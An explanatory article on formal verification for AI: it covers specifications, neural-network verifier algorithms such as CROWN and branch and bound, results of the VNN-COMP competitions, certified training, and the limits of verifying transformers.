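# Formal verification, safety-oriented programming languages and neurosymbolic programming for safety-critical AI

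## What a formal guarantee about an AI system says

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a stated property for every input or behaviour in a defined set. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers use it to find bugs and security holes in software. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces the idea to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a small program always terminates and returns the factorial of its input.

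Researchers began applying formal verification to AI more recently, and they take three approaches. Some prove properties of trained neural networks and of the vehicles, aircraft or software around them. Others design programming languages and compilers that express, preserve or enforce such properties. A third group works on neurosymbolic programming, which combines deep learning with program synthesis (the automatic search for a program that fits a specification or a set of examples) so that a machine can check the result.

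Turing could prove his program fully correct because mathematics already had a definition of the factorial. Nobody has a mathematical definition of recognising a cat or of translating English into Hindi, and Albarghouthi points out that this is why people use deep learning for such tasks. So researchers settle for verifying narrower properties that they can define.

### Two small networks

A neural network takes a list of numbers and computes another list in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry and applies a simple nonlinear function, most often ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output of one layer is the input of the next. A programmer can explain the purpose of each named variable and step in an ordinary program, but training a network only adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data, without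 giving any single weight a meaning that a person could reason from.

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) compares two networks, each with two inputs, three hidden units and one output. Network A computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). The last two terms always add up to x₂, so the output is x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂), which is the larger of the two inputs. Network B has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). These outputs suggest that it roughly computes the maximum, but a reader could not tell this from the weights.

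Suppose an engineer needs a network whose output is never less than either input. Network B passes when tested on (3, 2) and (4, 9) but fails on (4, 93), where its output is 92.79. A short proof shows that network A always has the property. If x₁ is greater than x₂, the output is x₁; otherwise it is x₂. The output is at least as large as both inputs in each case, and the two cases cover all of the infinitely many possible inputs. Network B needs more cases because each of its three ReLU units can be on or off, but working through them shows that the property holds whenever both inputs are between 0 and 9. It fails at (10, 10), where the output is 9.994. Whether network B has the property therefore depends on which inputs the engineer cares about, so a guarantee has to specify them.

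### The general form

Most guarantees about a network f have the same form: for all x in a set X, property P holds of f(x). Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, write P as h(x) > 0, where h is a number computed from the network's outputs. For an image classifier, h can be the correct class's score minus the highest score of any wrong class. X is often the set of images in which every pixel is within some ε of its value in one particular image. The property is then local robustness, meaning that the network's decision stays the same for all inputs within a given distance of one input.

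A specification is the property to be proved, written in a language with exact meaning. It usually has a precondition, which defines X, and a postcondition, which defines P. In one of Albarghouthi's examples, a network steers an aircraft away from intruders by scoring each possible manoeuvre and choosing the one with the lowest score. The precondition is that the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and flying slowly while the network's own aircraft flies fast. The postcondition is that the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500. A proof of this specification would not show that the network does nothing in that situation, because another manoeuvre could score lower. Other specifications compare two runs. Bollig's version of fairness, for instance, requires that two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features such as gender get the same decision.

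Testing evaluates P at finitely many points of X, so even a long and competent search can miss a violation. Zhou and colleagues demonstrated this by training 26 small networks, with 10 to 75 inputs each, to misclassify a few points chosen in advance while classifying everything around those points correctly. They then attacked the networks with an optimisation search, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with a second suite of attacks. In 206 cases the attacks found no error, although one existed. In the two networks where they measured the distance, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from the decision boundary, on inputs that range from −1 to 1. These networks were designed to defeat search, so the results do not estimate how often search misses such errors in ordinary networks.

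### How a verifier answers

A verifier is a program that checks a property by looking for a counterexample, meaning an x in X for which P fails. If it finds one, the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network once on that x. If it shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property. It may also report that it cannot decide.

Many verifiers use a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver for this search. The solver decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. ReLU is easy to express as constraints, because y = ReLU(z) means that either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z. The verifier encodes the whole network this way, adds the precondition and the negation of the postcondition, and runs the solver. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) explains that the answer "satisfiable"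 comes with a counterexample, and "unsatisfiable" means that the network behaves as desired. Every ReLU can double the number of cases, and much of the research on verification algorithms aims to avoid that growth.

One way to avoid it is over-approximation, which replaces the real set of behaviours with a simpler set that contains all of them and perhaps some that cannot occur. For example, when both inputs to network A are between 0 and 1, its output is also between 0 and 1. A cruder calculation bounds each term separately. ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 1, ReLU(x₂) is at most 1, and ReLU(−x₂) is 0, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This bound proves that the output never exceeds 3, but it is too loose to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5, even though that is also true.

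The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) allows a verifier three answers: holds, violated and unknown. A verifier is sound if it never reports that a property holds when it does not. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property. Safety depends on soundness because an unsound verifier can give its user a false guarantee, whereas an incomplete one sometimes gives no answer.

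Verifiers and people can also produce a certificate, an object that is easier to check than to find and whose validity implies the property. A proof is the standard example. People write proofs in proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, and the software checks them. A small part of the proof assistant, called the kernel, checks every step, so trust in the result depends on the kernel. Lean (2026) lists several independent reimplementations of its kernel, so a user can check the same proof with more than one. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a mathematician, a search algorithm or a language model found it.

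### Four things to prove something about

"Verified AI" can refer to proofs about quite different objects, and a guarantee about one of them does not carry over to the others.

The trained network is the narrowest object. A proof about it concerns a fixed function from numbers to numbers, as in the aircraft example, where the mathematics contains no model of the aircraft.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) argue in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that a specification is often easier to write for the physical or software system that contains a network than for the network itself. Nobody can define in pixels what a pedestrian looks like, but it is straightforward to require that a moving car keep a minimum distance from every object. The difficulty is then in describing the brakes, the sensors and the road mathematically, which the proof requires.

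A proof can also concern the actions an AI system is allowed to take. For example, a robot's network might propose moves, while a short piece of ordinary code blocks "right" whenever a sensor reports an obstacle on the right. Engineers can prove this code correct without analysing the network, so the robot will not move right when its sensor reports an obstacle there, whatever the network proposes. They still need a safe action to replace the blocked one.

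A formal guarantee can also cover a program that an AI system writes. The network can stay opaque, since the proof is about the program. For example, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file-compression program in Lean, and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. The post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author had another AI agent attack the program. Over 105 million automated test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It found two bugs elsewhere, and both concern what a guarantee depends on.

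### What every guarantee depends on

Every formal guarantee is conditional on a specification, on a model of the thing it describes and on a checker that works correctly.

The specification has to cover what people care about. lean-zip had no theorems about its archive reader, the part that opens ZIP files. A 156-byte file with a stated content size of several exabytes makes the reader request more memory than the machine has and crash, even though the proof about compression remains true. Albarghouthi and several other verification researchers hold that specification is harder than verification. Machine learning strengthens their case, since the tasks people most want to specify are the ones they could not define in the first place.

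A formal guarantee is reliable only if the model behind it matches reality. The other bug in the lean-zip case was a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs run on. Every proof about such a program assumes that the runtime is correct. The developers of seL4, a verified microkernel (the core of an operating system), are unusually explicit about their assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them, including that about 340 lines of assembly code in the ARM version and about 1,200 lines of boot code are correct, and that the hardware works as the model predicts. Their confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, so a secret could still leak through how long an operation takes. They reasonably see the list as an achievement, because someone who wants to trust the system can examine a few specific assumptions instead of many thousands of lines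 of code. A guarantee about an AI system that acts in the open world also requires a model of that world, and the proposal for guaranteed safe AI depends on whether anyone can build one.

The checker has to be sound in its implementation as well as in theory. Zhou and colleagues ran four leading network verifiers on their planted counterexamples, and three declared false properties proved. Two of these, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, relied on the same software library, which mishandled one kind of layer. On one network, both declared all nine false properties proved in one of their settings. Developers commonly test a verifier by comparing its answers with those of other verifiers, but comparing these two could have made the wrong answers look correct. The library's developers have since fixed the error. Proof assistants have much smaller trusted parts, but they can also have soundness flaws.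 *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) describes one, found in July 2026 and quickly fixed, that let false statements pass as proved, and *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports another.

### The verified AI agenda

Seshia and colleagues first set out why formal verification is harder for AI than for ordinary software, in a paper they circulated in July 2016 and revised in October 2017. They start from the standard set-up, in which a verifier takes a model of the system S, a model of its environment E and a property Φ, and outputs yes or no depending on whether S satisfies Φ in E. Engineers can usually supply all three for a chip or a device driver, but for an AI system each of them is a problem, and so are the tools that process them. The paper describes five challenges and pairs each with a principle.

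| Challenge | What makes it hard for AI | Proposed principle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modelling the environment | Nobody can list every relevant variable in rush-hour traffic | Identify the assumptions the system relies on, monitor them at run time and gather data actively |
| Specification | Tasks such as recognising a person resist formal definition | Specify the behaviour of the whole system, and use quantitative specifications for learned parts |
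| Modelling systems that learn | Networks have very many parameters and may change with new data | Develop abstractions of learned components, and explanations from them |
| Computational engines | Most tools answer yes-or-no questions about systems far simpler than a self-driving car | Develop randomised and quantitative formal methods |
| Correctness by construction | No theory covers the joining of learned and ordinary components | Synthesise components from data under a specification, and combine design-time with run-time checks |

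The environment problem shows why older methods do not simply carry over. Verification engineers traditionally over-approximate the environment, letting it do anything within broad limits. But if the other cars on a road may do anything physically possible, some of them can always cause a crash, and the verifier reports violations that no driver would encounter. Seshia and colleagues propose that designers instead find an assumption A, perhaps about the speeds of nearby vehicles, under which the system provably satisfies Φ. The car would then monitor A as it drives. This guarantee is weaker because it holds only while A does, but the car can detect when A fails. When they wrote, Seshia and colleagues had extracted such assumptions only in simple cases.

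They also use "formal verification" more loosely than most, to include simulations that search for violations of a formal specification. Such simulations can show that a property fails but cannot prove that it holds.

Parts of the agenda remain unfinished ten years later. *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026), a report on a research meeting held in Japan in March 2026, still lists constructing formal specifications and scalable verification among the open problems. Lei Ma, one of the speakers, argued that large general-purpose models require statistical analysis, whereas ordinary software allows a proof or a counterexample. Ma also asked which properties of these models can be formally verified at all.

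## How a property of a trained network is proved

Verification algorithms differ in how tightly they bound a network's output and in how much computation they need. They can be compared on a very small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The network computes two hidden values, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and returns their sum, y = h₁ + h₂. The claim to prove is that y never exceeds 2.5.

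The claim is true. The largest output is 2, which the network returns whenever x₁ = 1. A verifier has to prove the claim for every input in the square, and the two methods that need the least computation fail to do so.

### Interval bounds

The method that needs the least computation calculates a lower and an upper limit on each neuron's value, one layer at a time. It finds the upper limit of a weighted sum by using each input's upper limit where the weight is positive and its lower limit where the weight is negative. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the method can apply it directly to both limits.

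In the example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2. The two hidden values therefore lie between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that y ≤ 2.5.

The bound is loose because it treats the two hidden values as independent. h₁ equals 2 only when x₂ = 1, and h₂ equals 2 only when x₂ = −1, so they can never both equal 2. In a deep network the looseness compounds, since each layer starts from limits that are already too wide. But interval bounds are fast to compute, taking about as much computation as running the network twice.

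### Linear relaxation

A tighter method bounds each neuron by a linear function of the inputs instead of by a number. Let z be the value that enters a ReLU, with l ≤ z ≤ u. If l is at least 0, the output h is exactly z. If u is at most 0, the output is exactly 0. Only when l is negative and u is positive is the neuron uncertain, and then the straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u) lies on or above the graph of ReLU. This gives

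h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Both neurons in the example have l = −2 and u = 2, so h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. Adding these cancels x₂ and gives y ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. Interval bounds give only y ≤ 4 because they don't track how both neurons depend on x₂. The bound of 3 is still too loose to prove the property.

CROWN (2018) extends this calculation to deep networks by working backwards. It starts from the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, replaces each hidden value with a linear bound, rewrites the result in terms of the layer before, and continues until only the inputs are left. A linear function over a box is largest at one of the corners, which is easy to find. CROWN also needs l and u for every hidden neuron, which it gets by running the same procedure on each hidden layer first.

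When a hidden value has a negative weight, an upper bound on the output requires a lower bound on that value. The bound h ≥ αz is valid for any α between 0 and 1, but the choice of α can greatly affect how tight the output bound is. Suppose the verifier computes a lower bound on y in the example, using the same α for both neurons. Then y ≥ 2αx₁, which is at least −2α. Setting α = 1 gives −2, while α = 0 gives 0, the true minimum. In a large network no single α works best for every neuron, so α-CROWN (2021) adjusts all the α values by gradient ascent. Every setting it tries gives a valid bound, so the optimisation can stop at any time without losing soundness.

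Other verifiers use zonotopes. Each point in a zonotope is a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. In the example, x₁ and x₂ are themselves such unknowns, and each uncertain ReLU adds one more. Sharing unknowns preserves the link between the two neurons, and a standard calculation also gives y ≤ 3.

### Branch and bound

Linear relaxation of a ReLU network loses precision only at uncertain neurons. Branch and bound removes the uncertainty by treating z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 as separate cases and bounding each one. The proof for the example goes as follows.

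- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and y = h₂ ≤ 2. The claim holds in this case, and the verifier need not split it further.
- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, then h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂, but h₂ is still uncertain. Linear relaxation gives y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which reaches 3 when both inputs are 1. The verifier has to split again, on x₁ − x₂.
  - If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.
  - If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ ≤ 2.

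The three final cases cover every input, so the claim is proved. The procedure is also complete for ReLU networks, because they have finitely many neurons to split on. Once the sign of every neuron is fixed, the network is linear and the verifier can compute its exact maximum.

Each case comes with a constraint such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, and β-CROWN (2021) uses such constraints to tighten the bounds. Suppose a verifier needs an upper bound on 2x₁ + x₂ in the first case. Over the whole square, the expression can reach 3. But x₁ + x₂ is never positive in this case, so subtracting β(x₁ + x₂) for some β ≥ 0 never decreases the expression, and an upper bound on the result is also an upper bound on the original. With β = 1 the result is x₁, which is at most 1, and 1 is the true maximum. The method cannot bring the bound below 3 in the second case above, because the corner where the bound reaches 3 satisfies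 the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, so the proof needs another split.

A verifier can also split the input region instead of the neurons. If it divides the range of x₁ at 0 and at 0.5, linear relaxation bounds y by about 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4 on the three pieces, which again proves the claim. Even interval bounds are enough if the verifier divides the range of x₂ into four equal pieces, since the largest bound is then exactly 2.5. Input splitting works well for networks with a handful of inputs, but it is impractical for a small colour image with 3,072 input values, because halving every range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

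### Exact encodings

The same problem can go to a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each uncertain neuron, the encoding adds a variable a that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, with four constraints:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ua, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h = z. If a = 0, the first and third force h = 0. The solver then finds the exact maximum of y.

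Solvers begin by allowing a to take any value between 0 and 1. The last two constraints together then let h be as large as u(z − l)/(u − l), the bound from linear relaxation. In the example, the solver's first answer is y = 3, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, with both a variables at 3/4 and both hidden values at 1.5. The real network returns 2 for that input. To remove such false solutions, the solver tries a = 0 and a = 1 separately, which is the same split on a neuron's sign as before.

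The two approaches therefore search similarly and differ mainly in how they compute bounds. A mixed-integer solver typically solves a full linear program for each case. α,β-CROWN, a verifier led by a team at the University of Illinois, uses CROWN bounds, which take less computation and which a graphics processor can compute for many cases in parallel. Its developers still use mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, according to their description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Before doing so, they tighten l and u with α-CROWN, which helps because the constraints above are looser when l and u are far apart.

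An SMT solver looks for a counterexample, here an input with y > 2.5, but trying both cases of every ReLU is slow. Reluplex, which Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and three colleagues published in 2017, postpones the choice. It treats z and h as separate variables and uses the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to find values that satisfy the linear constraints alone. These values may include a pair such as z = 1 and h = 1.5, which no ReLU can produce. Reluplex repairs such a pair by changing one of the two values, and splits on the neuron's sign only if repeated repairs fail.

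NeuralSAT, by Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, combines an SMT-style search with bounds computed by over-approximation. It also learns from failed branches. In the example, once the solver shows that y > 2.5 is impossible when x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, it can record that the first neuron must be on in any counterexample. In a network with n uncertain neurons, a recorded conflict that involves k of them rules out 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ combinations of signs.

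### Why the number of cases can explode

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether some input satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. It belongs to NP because a solution is easy to check. Given the right on-or-off pattern for the neurons, the network becomes linear, and a linear program finds the input in polynomial time.

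Deciding whether any input to a ReLU network produces outputs that meet given conditions is as hard as any problem in NP, because such a network can encode 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause of a logical formula. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause such as "p or q or not r", the hidden unit ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r)) equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it equals 1 only if every clause is true. Because inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, a second output sums ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over every variable x. Each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second 0.

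No known algorithm solves every NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. A verifier that splits on the signs of n uncertain neurons may have to check up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

This applies to the worst case. Over a small set of inputs, most neurons may keep the same sign, and one good bound can settle a case that contains billions of sign patterns. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built a competition benchmark in the same way from 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables each. Half of the formulas have solutions and half do not, so the organisers know the right answers in advance. Kaulen and colleagues report that three verifiers solved all 100. But no polynomial-time algorithm is available, so an engineer generally cannot predict from a network's size how long a proof will take.

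### From days to seconds on ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu uses 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each network's five inputs describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and its five outputs are the manoeuvre scores from the earlier aircraft example. The ten properties to check include the limit on the score for doing nothing. Researchers now check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 verification problems.

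The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs did not finish. In the 2025 competition, each verifier had 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a third tool, nnenum, solved all 186 problems. They proved the property in 139 and found a counterexample in 47, so the networks fail about a quarter of the checks. A year later, the French verifier PyRAT needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45 problems, according to the run times listed in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). Some of this progress comes from faster hardware, but much of it comes from better bounds and less frequent splitting.

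SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 competition, shows how much splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, but never splits. On ACAS Xu it found 38 of the 47 counterexamples but only 54 of the 139 proofs. The other 85 properties are true, but as in the small example, a single relaxation is too loose to prove them.

### The 2025 competition

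VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, with networks and specifications in common file formats. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances whose time limits add up to at most six hours. The participants vote on the benchmarks. Those supported by at least half of the teams form the regular track, and the rest form the extended track. In 2025 there were 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Eight teams entered and one withdrew.

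A tool gains 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, gets none for an unanswered instance and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4.

The networks ranged from a 275-parameter controller for a simulated quadrotor to VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN solved every instance on several benchmarks with small networks or few inputs, including ACAS Xu and a set of 1,080 problems about sentence classifiers. On image classifiers, it solved 85% of instances for fully connected networks with up to about a million parameters, and 64.5% for two larger networks for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

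The shares for CIFAR-100 describe only the harder images, because the α,β-CROWN team, which contributed that benchmark, removed every image for which plain CROWN already gives a proof.

The 2025 scores also have a flaw. When two tools give opposite answers, the organisers accept the reported violation if the tool can produce a valid counterexample. But Kaulen and colleagues found that, because of rounding, the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and narrowly miss on another. So they published two rankings, one strict and one with a small tolerance. In the strict ranking, NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, scored highest on CIFAR-100 with 190 claimed proofs, while α,β-CROWN received credit for 29 counterexamples. Since there were only 200 instances, at least 19 must have earned points for opposite answers. With the tolerance, NNV's wrong answers across the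 regular track rose from 0 to 19, and α,β-CROWN scored a perfect 1,600.

### The July 2026 competition

The next edition was larger, with 24 regular benchmarks, 6 extended benchmarks and 13 tools. The organisers tightened the check on counterexamples. The input must now satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the output with one fixed version of the software. A counterexample that is valid only within a small output tolerance still earns points, but it no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof.

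| Tool | Main method | 2025 score (of 1,600) | 2026 score (of 2,400) | Instances solved in 2026 (of 3,373) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | Linear relaxation with branch and bound | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | A mixture of most methods above | did not enter | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes with branch and bound | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | SMT-style search with learned conflicts | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
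| NNV | Sets defined by linear constraints | 796.4 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| CORA | Zonotopes with splitting | 987.2 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 |
| SuperSimple | Linear relaxation without splitting | did not enter | 665.3 | 1,551 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances in the regular track and SuperSimple 46%. Nearly a third of all instances come from the small sentence classifiers, so these totals flatter the tools. The results for individual benchmarks are more informative.

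| Benchmark | Parameters | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 100% | 89.2% | 96.9% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 100% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 61.5% | 31.5% | 35.0% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 80.0% | 68.5% | 59.5% |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 88.5% | 68.0% | 55.0% |
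| VGG-16 | 138 million | 100% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

A network's number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but its benchmark has only 18 instances, and some of them change a single pixel, which leaves few neurons uncertain. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but much harder to verify, partly because their attention layers contain products and other nonlinear functions that are difficult to bound. A benchmark can also have a high share of solved instances but few proofs. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights, α,β-CROWN solved 36 of 45 instances, all by finding counterexamples, and no tool proved the property for any instance.

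Vibecheck was the surprise runner-up in the 2026 results. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It had no recorded wrong answers and beat several verifiers that research groups had developed over years. These test results are good evidence that the program works, but nobody has proved that Vibecheck or any of its main competitors is sound.

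The competition can only detect a false proof if some tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a verifier called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN managed 123. ACT received full marks because no tool found a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had removed most images for which an attack succeeds, which makes false proofs hard to detect. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. It is therefore unclear from the scores whether its result is a real advance or a bug.

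NeuralSAT received 94 penalties, 86 of them on the sentence classifiers. Without any penalties it would have finished third instead of fourth. The published count combines false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, although only the false proofs make a verifier unsound. Ladner and colleagues' longer-term remedy is to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

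### Training networks that are easier to verify

Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify. In certified training, the loss depends on computed bounds as well as on the network's actual outputs. For each training image, the simplest version calculates interval bounds on the class scores over all permitted changes to the image. It then takes the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for every other class, and trains the network to classify correctly even with those scores. Gradient descent can reduce this loss by making the network more robust or by tightening the bounds, and both help with verification.

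The small example shows why this reduces accuracy. A network that computes 2·ReLU(x₁) also satisfies y ≤ 2.5, and interval bounds prove it immediately because they give an upper bound of exactly 2. This network agrees with the original whenever |x₁| ≥ |x₂|, but at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it returns 0 where the original returns 1. Certified training favours functions like this one, which are simple enough for easily computed bounds to be tight, but it removes some detail that is useful for classification.

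Recent methods reduce this drawback by combining the interval loss with the loss on adversarial examples, which are images that an attack has slightly altered to make them hard for the network to classify. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers for the 2026 competition with one such method, MTL-IBP. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly with a proof that no permitted change alters the class. The permitted change is given per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

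| Images and permitted change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
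| TinyImageNet, 1 step | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and good classifiers with ordinary training get more than 95% of them right. Certified training against changes of two brightness steps, which a person would hardly notice, lowers that accuracy by more than ten percentage points, and about a third of the images still have no proof. When the training covers changes of eight steps, the network misclassifies more than 40% of unaltered images. Few engineers would accept that in a product, so certified training is currently more realistic for small controllers than for image recognition.

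The two networks in the first rows also show how the verifier limits what training can achieve. The wide network has higher ordinary accuracy and lower certified accuracy than the standard network. The measurements do not show which is more robust, because α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14.33% of the wide network's images, which may or may not be robust. The wide network's true robust accuracy could be from 60.28% to 74.61%, compared with 66.04% to 72.62% for the standard network. Kaulen argues that verification time is becoming a major bottleneck for this research, since a more robust network is of little practical use if nobody can complete the proofs.

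## What can be proved about language models

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each token that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention. Bound propagation has produced proofs about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the transformers it can handle are much smaller. Researchers have therefore had to prove a different kind of statement about large language models.

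### Why the methods for classifiers do not carry over

In the networks of the previous section, each neuron adds up its inputs with weights that training has fixed. An attention head computes its weights from the input. It turns each token's vector into three others, called a query, a key and a value. To process token i, it gives every token j that it can read a score, s_j = q_i · k_j (up to a constant factor), and then applies softmax, which converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

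a_j = e^(s_j) / Σ e^(s_l).

The head outputs the average of the values, using these weights. Both q_i and k_j depend on the input, so a verifier has to bound products of two unknowns.

If q and k are numbers between −1 and 1, their product is at most 1 + q − k and also at most 1 − q + k. At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1, the first bound gives 3, and the second gives exactly −1. At q = −1 and k = 1, the first bound is exact and the second gives 3. An established method for transformers always uses the first bound. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) combines the two. The smaller of them equals (1 + q − k) − ReLU(2q − 2k), and linear relaxation of this ReLU gives the upper bound 1 + (1 − 2α)(q − k) for any α between 0 and 1. A verifier can then tune α for each product, as α-CROWN does for each neuron.

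*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that attention is hard to bound because of the product of queries and keys, not because of softmax. If the values are fixed and each score can vary freely within a known range, a verifier can find the exact worst case by sorting the values. If the query and a key can both vary within boxes, finding the worst case for a single head is NP-hard, even with two tokens.

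Local robustness is also a less natural property for text than for images, because a pixel can become slightly brighter but a token can only be replaced by another token. Verifiers usually get around this by allowing any change of up to ε to a word's vector. Most vectors within that distance correspond to no word, and a real synonym may be farther away.

A single attention head is easier to verify against a list of permitted synonyms than against a region. Let s_j be token j's attention score and h_j its value along the direction of interest. The head's output along that direction exceeds a threshold λ exactly when Σ e^(s_j)(h_j − λ) is positive. If the query is fixed, each term depends on only one word, so the verifier can choose the worst synonym for each word separately. With ten words and 20 synonyms each, it checks 200 terms instead of about ten trillion sentences. This doesn't work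 in deeper layers, where every token's vector already depends on the other words.

A classifier produces its answer in one run of the network, while a language model samples a token from its predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again. Verifying a language model therefore means proving properties of a probability distribution over whole responses. Nobody has a formula over tokens for "harmful" or "honest", so researchers prove guarantees about which responses pass an oracle, a program that accepts or rejects a response, such as a forbidden-word filter or a trained classifier.

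### What complexity theory rules out

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether a given encoder, a transformer that reads a whole text and classifies it, accepts any text at all. Many verification problems contain this question. For example, to prove that an encoder accepts only texts in which every key is followed by a value, a verifier has to show that the encoder accepts no text that breaks this rule.

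The answer depends on what limits the encoder has:

- With no limit on the length of the text, the problem is undecidable for encoders that use hardmax, a version of softmax that puts all the weight on the highest score. No algorithm can answer correctly for every such encoder, even if the precision of the arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.
- With a maximum length, the problem is decidable but at least NP-hard.
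- With a fixed number of bits for every quantity, it is also decidable, but it is NEXPTIME-hard for encoders with arbitrary position information. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve such a problem, and unlike for NP-complete problems, this is already a theorem.

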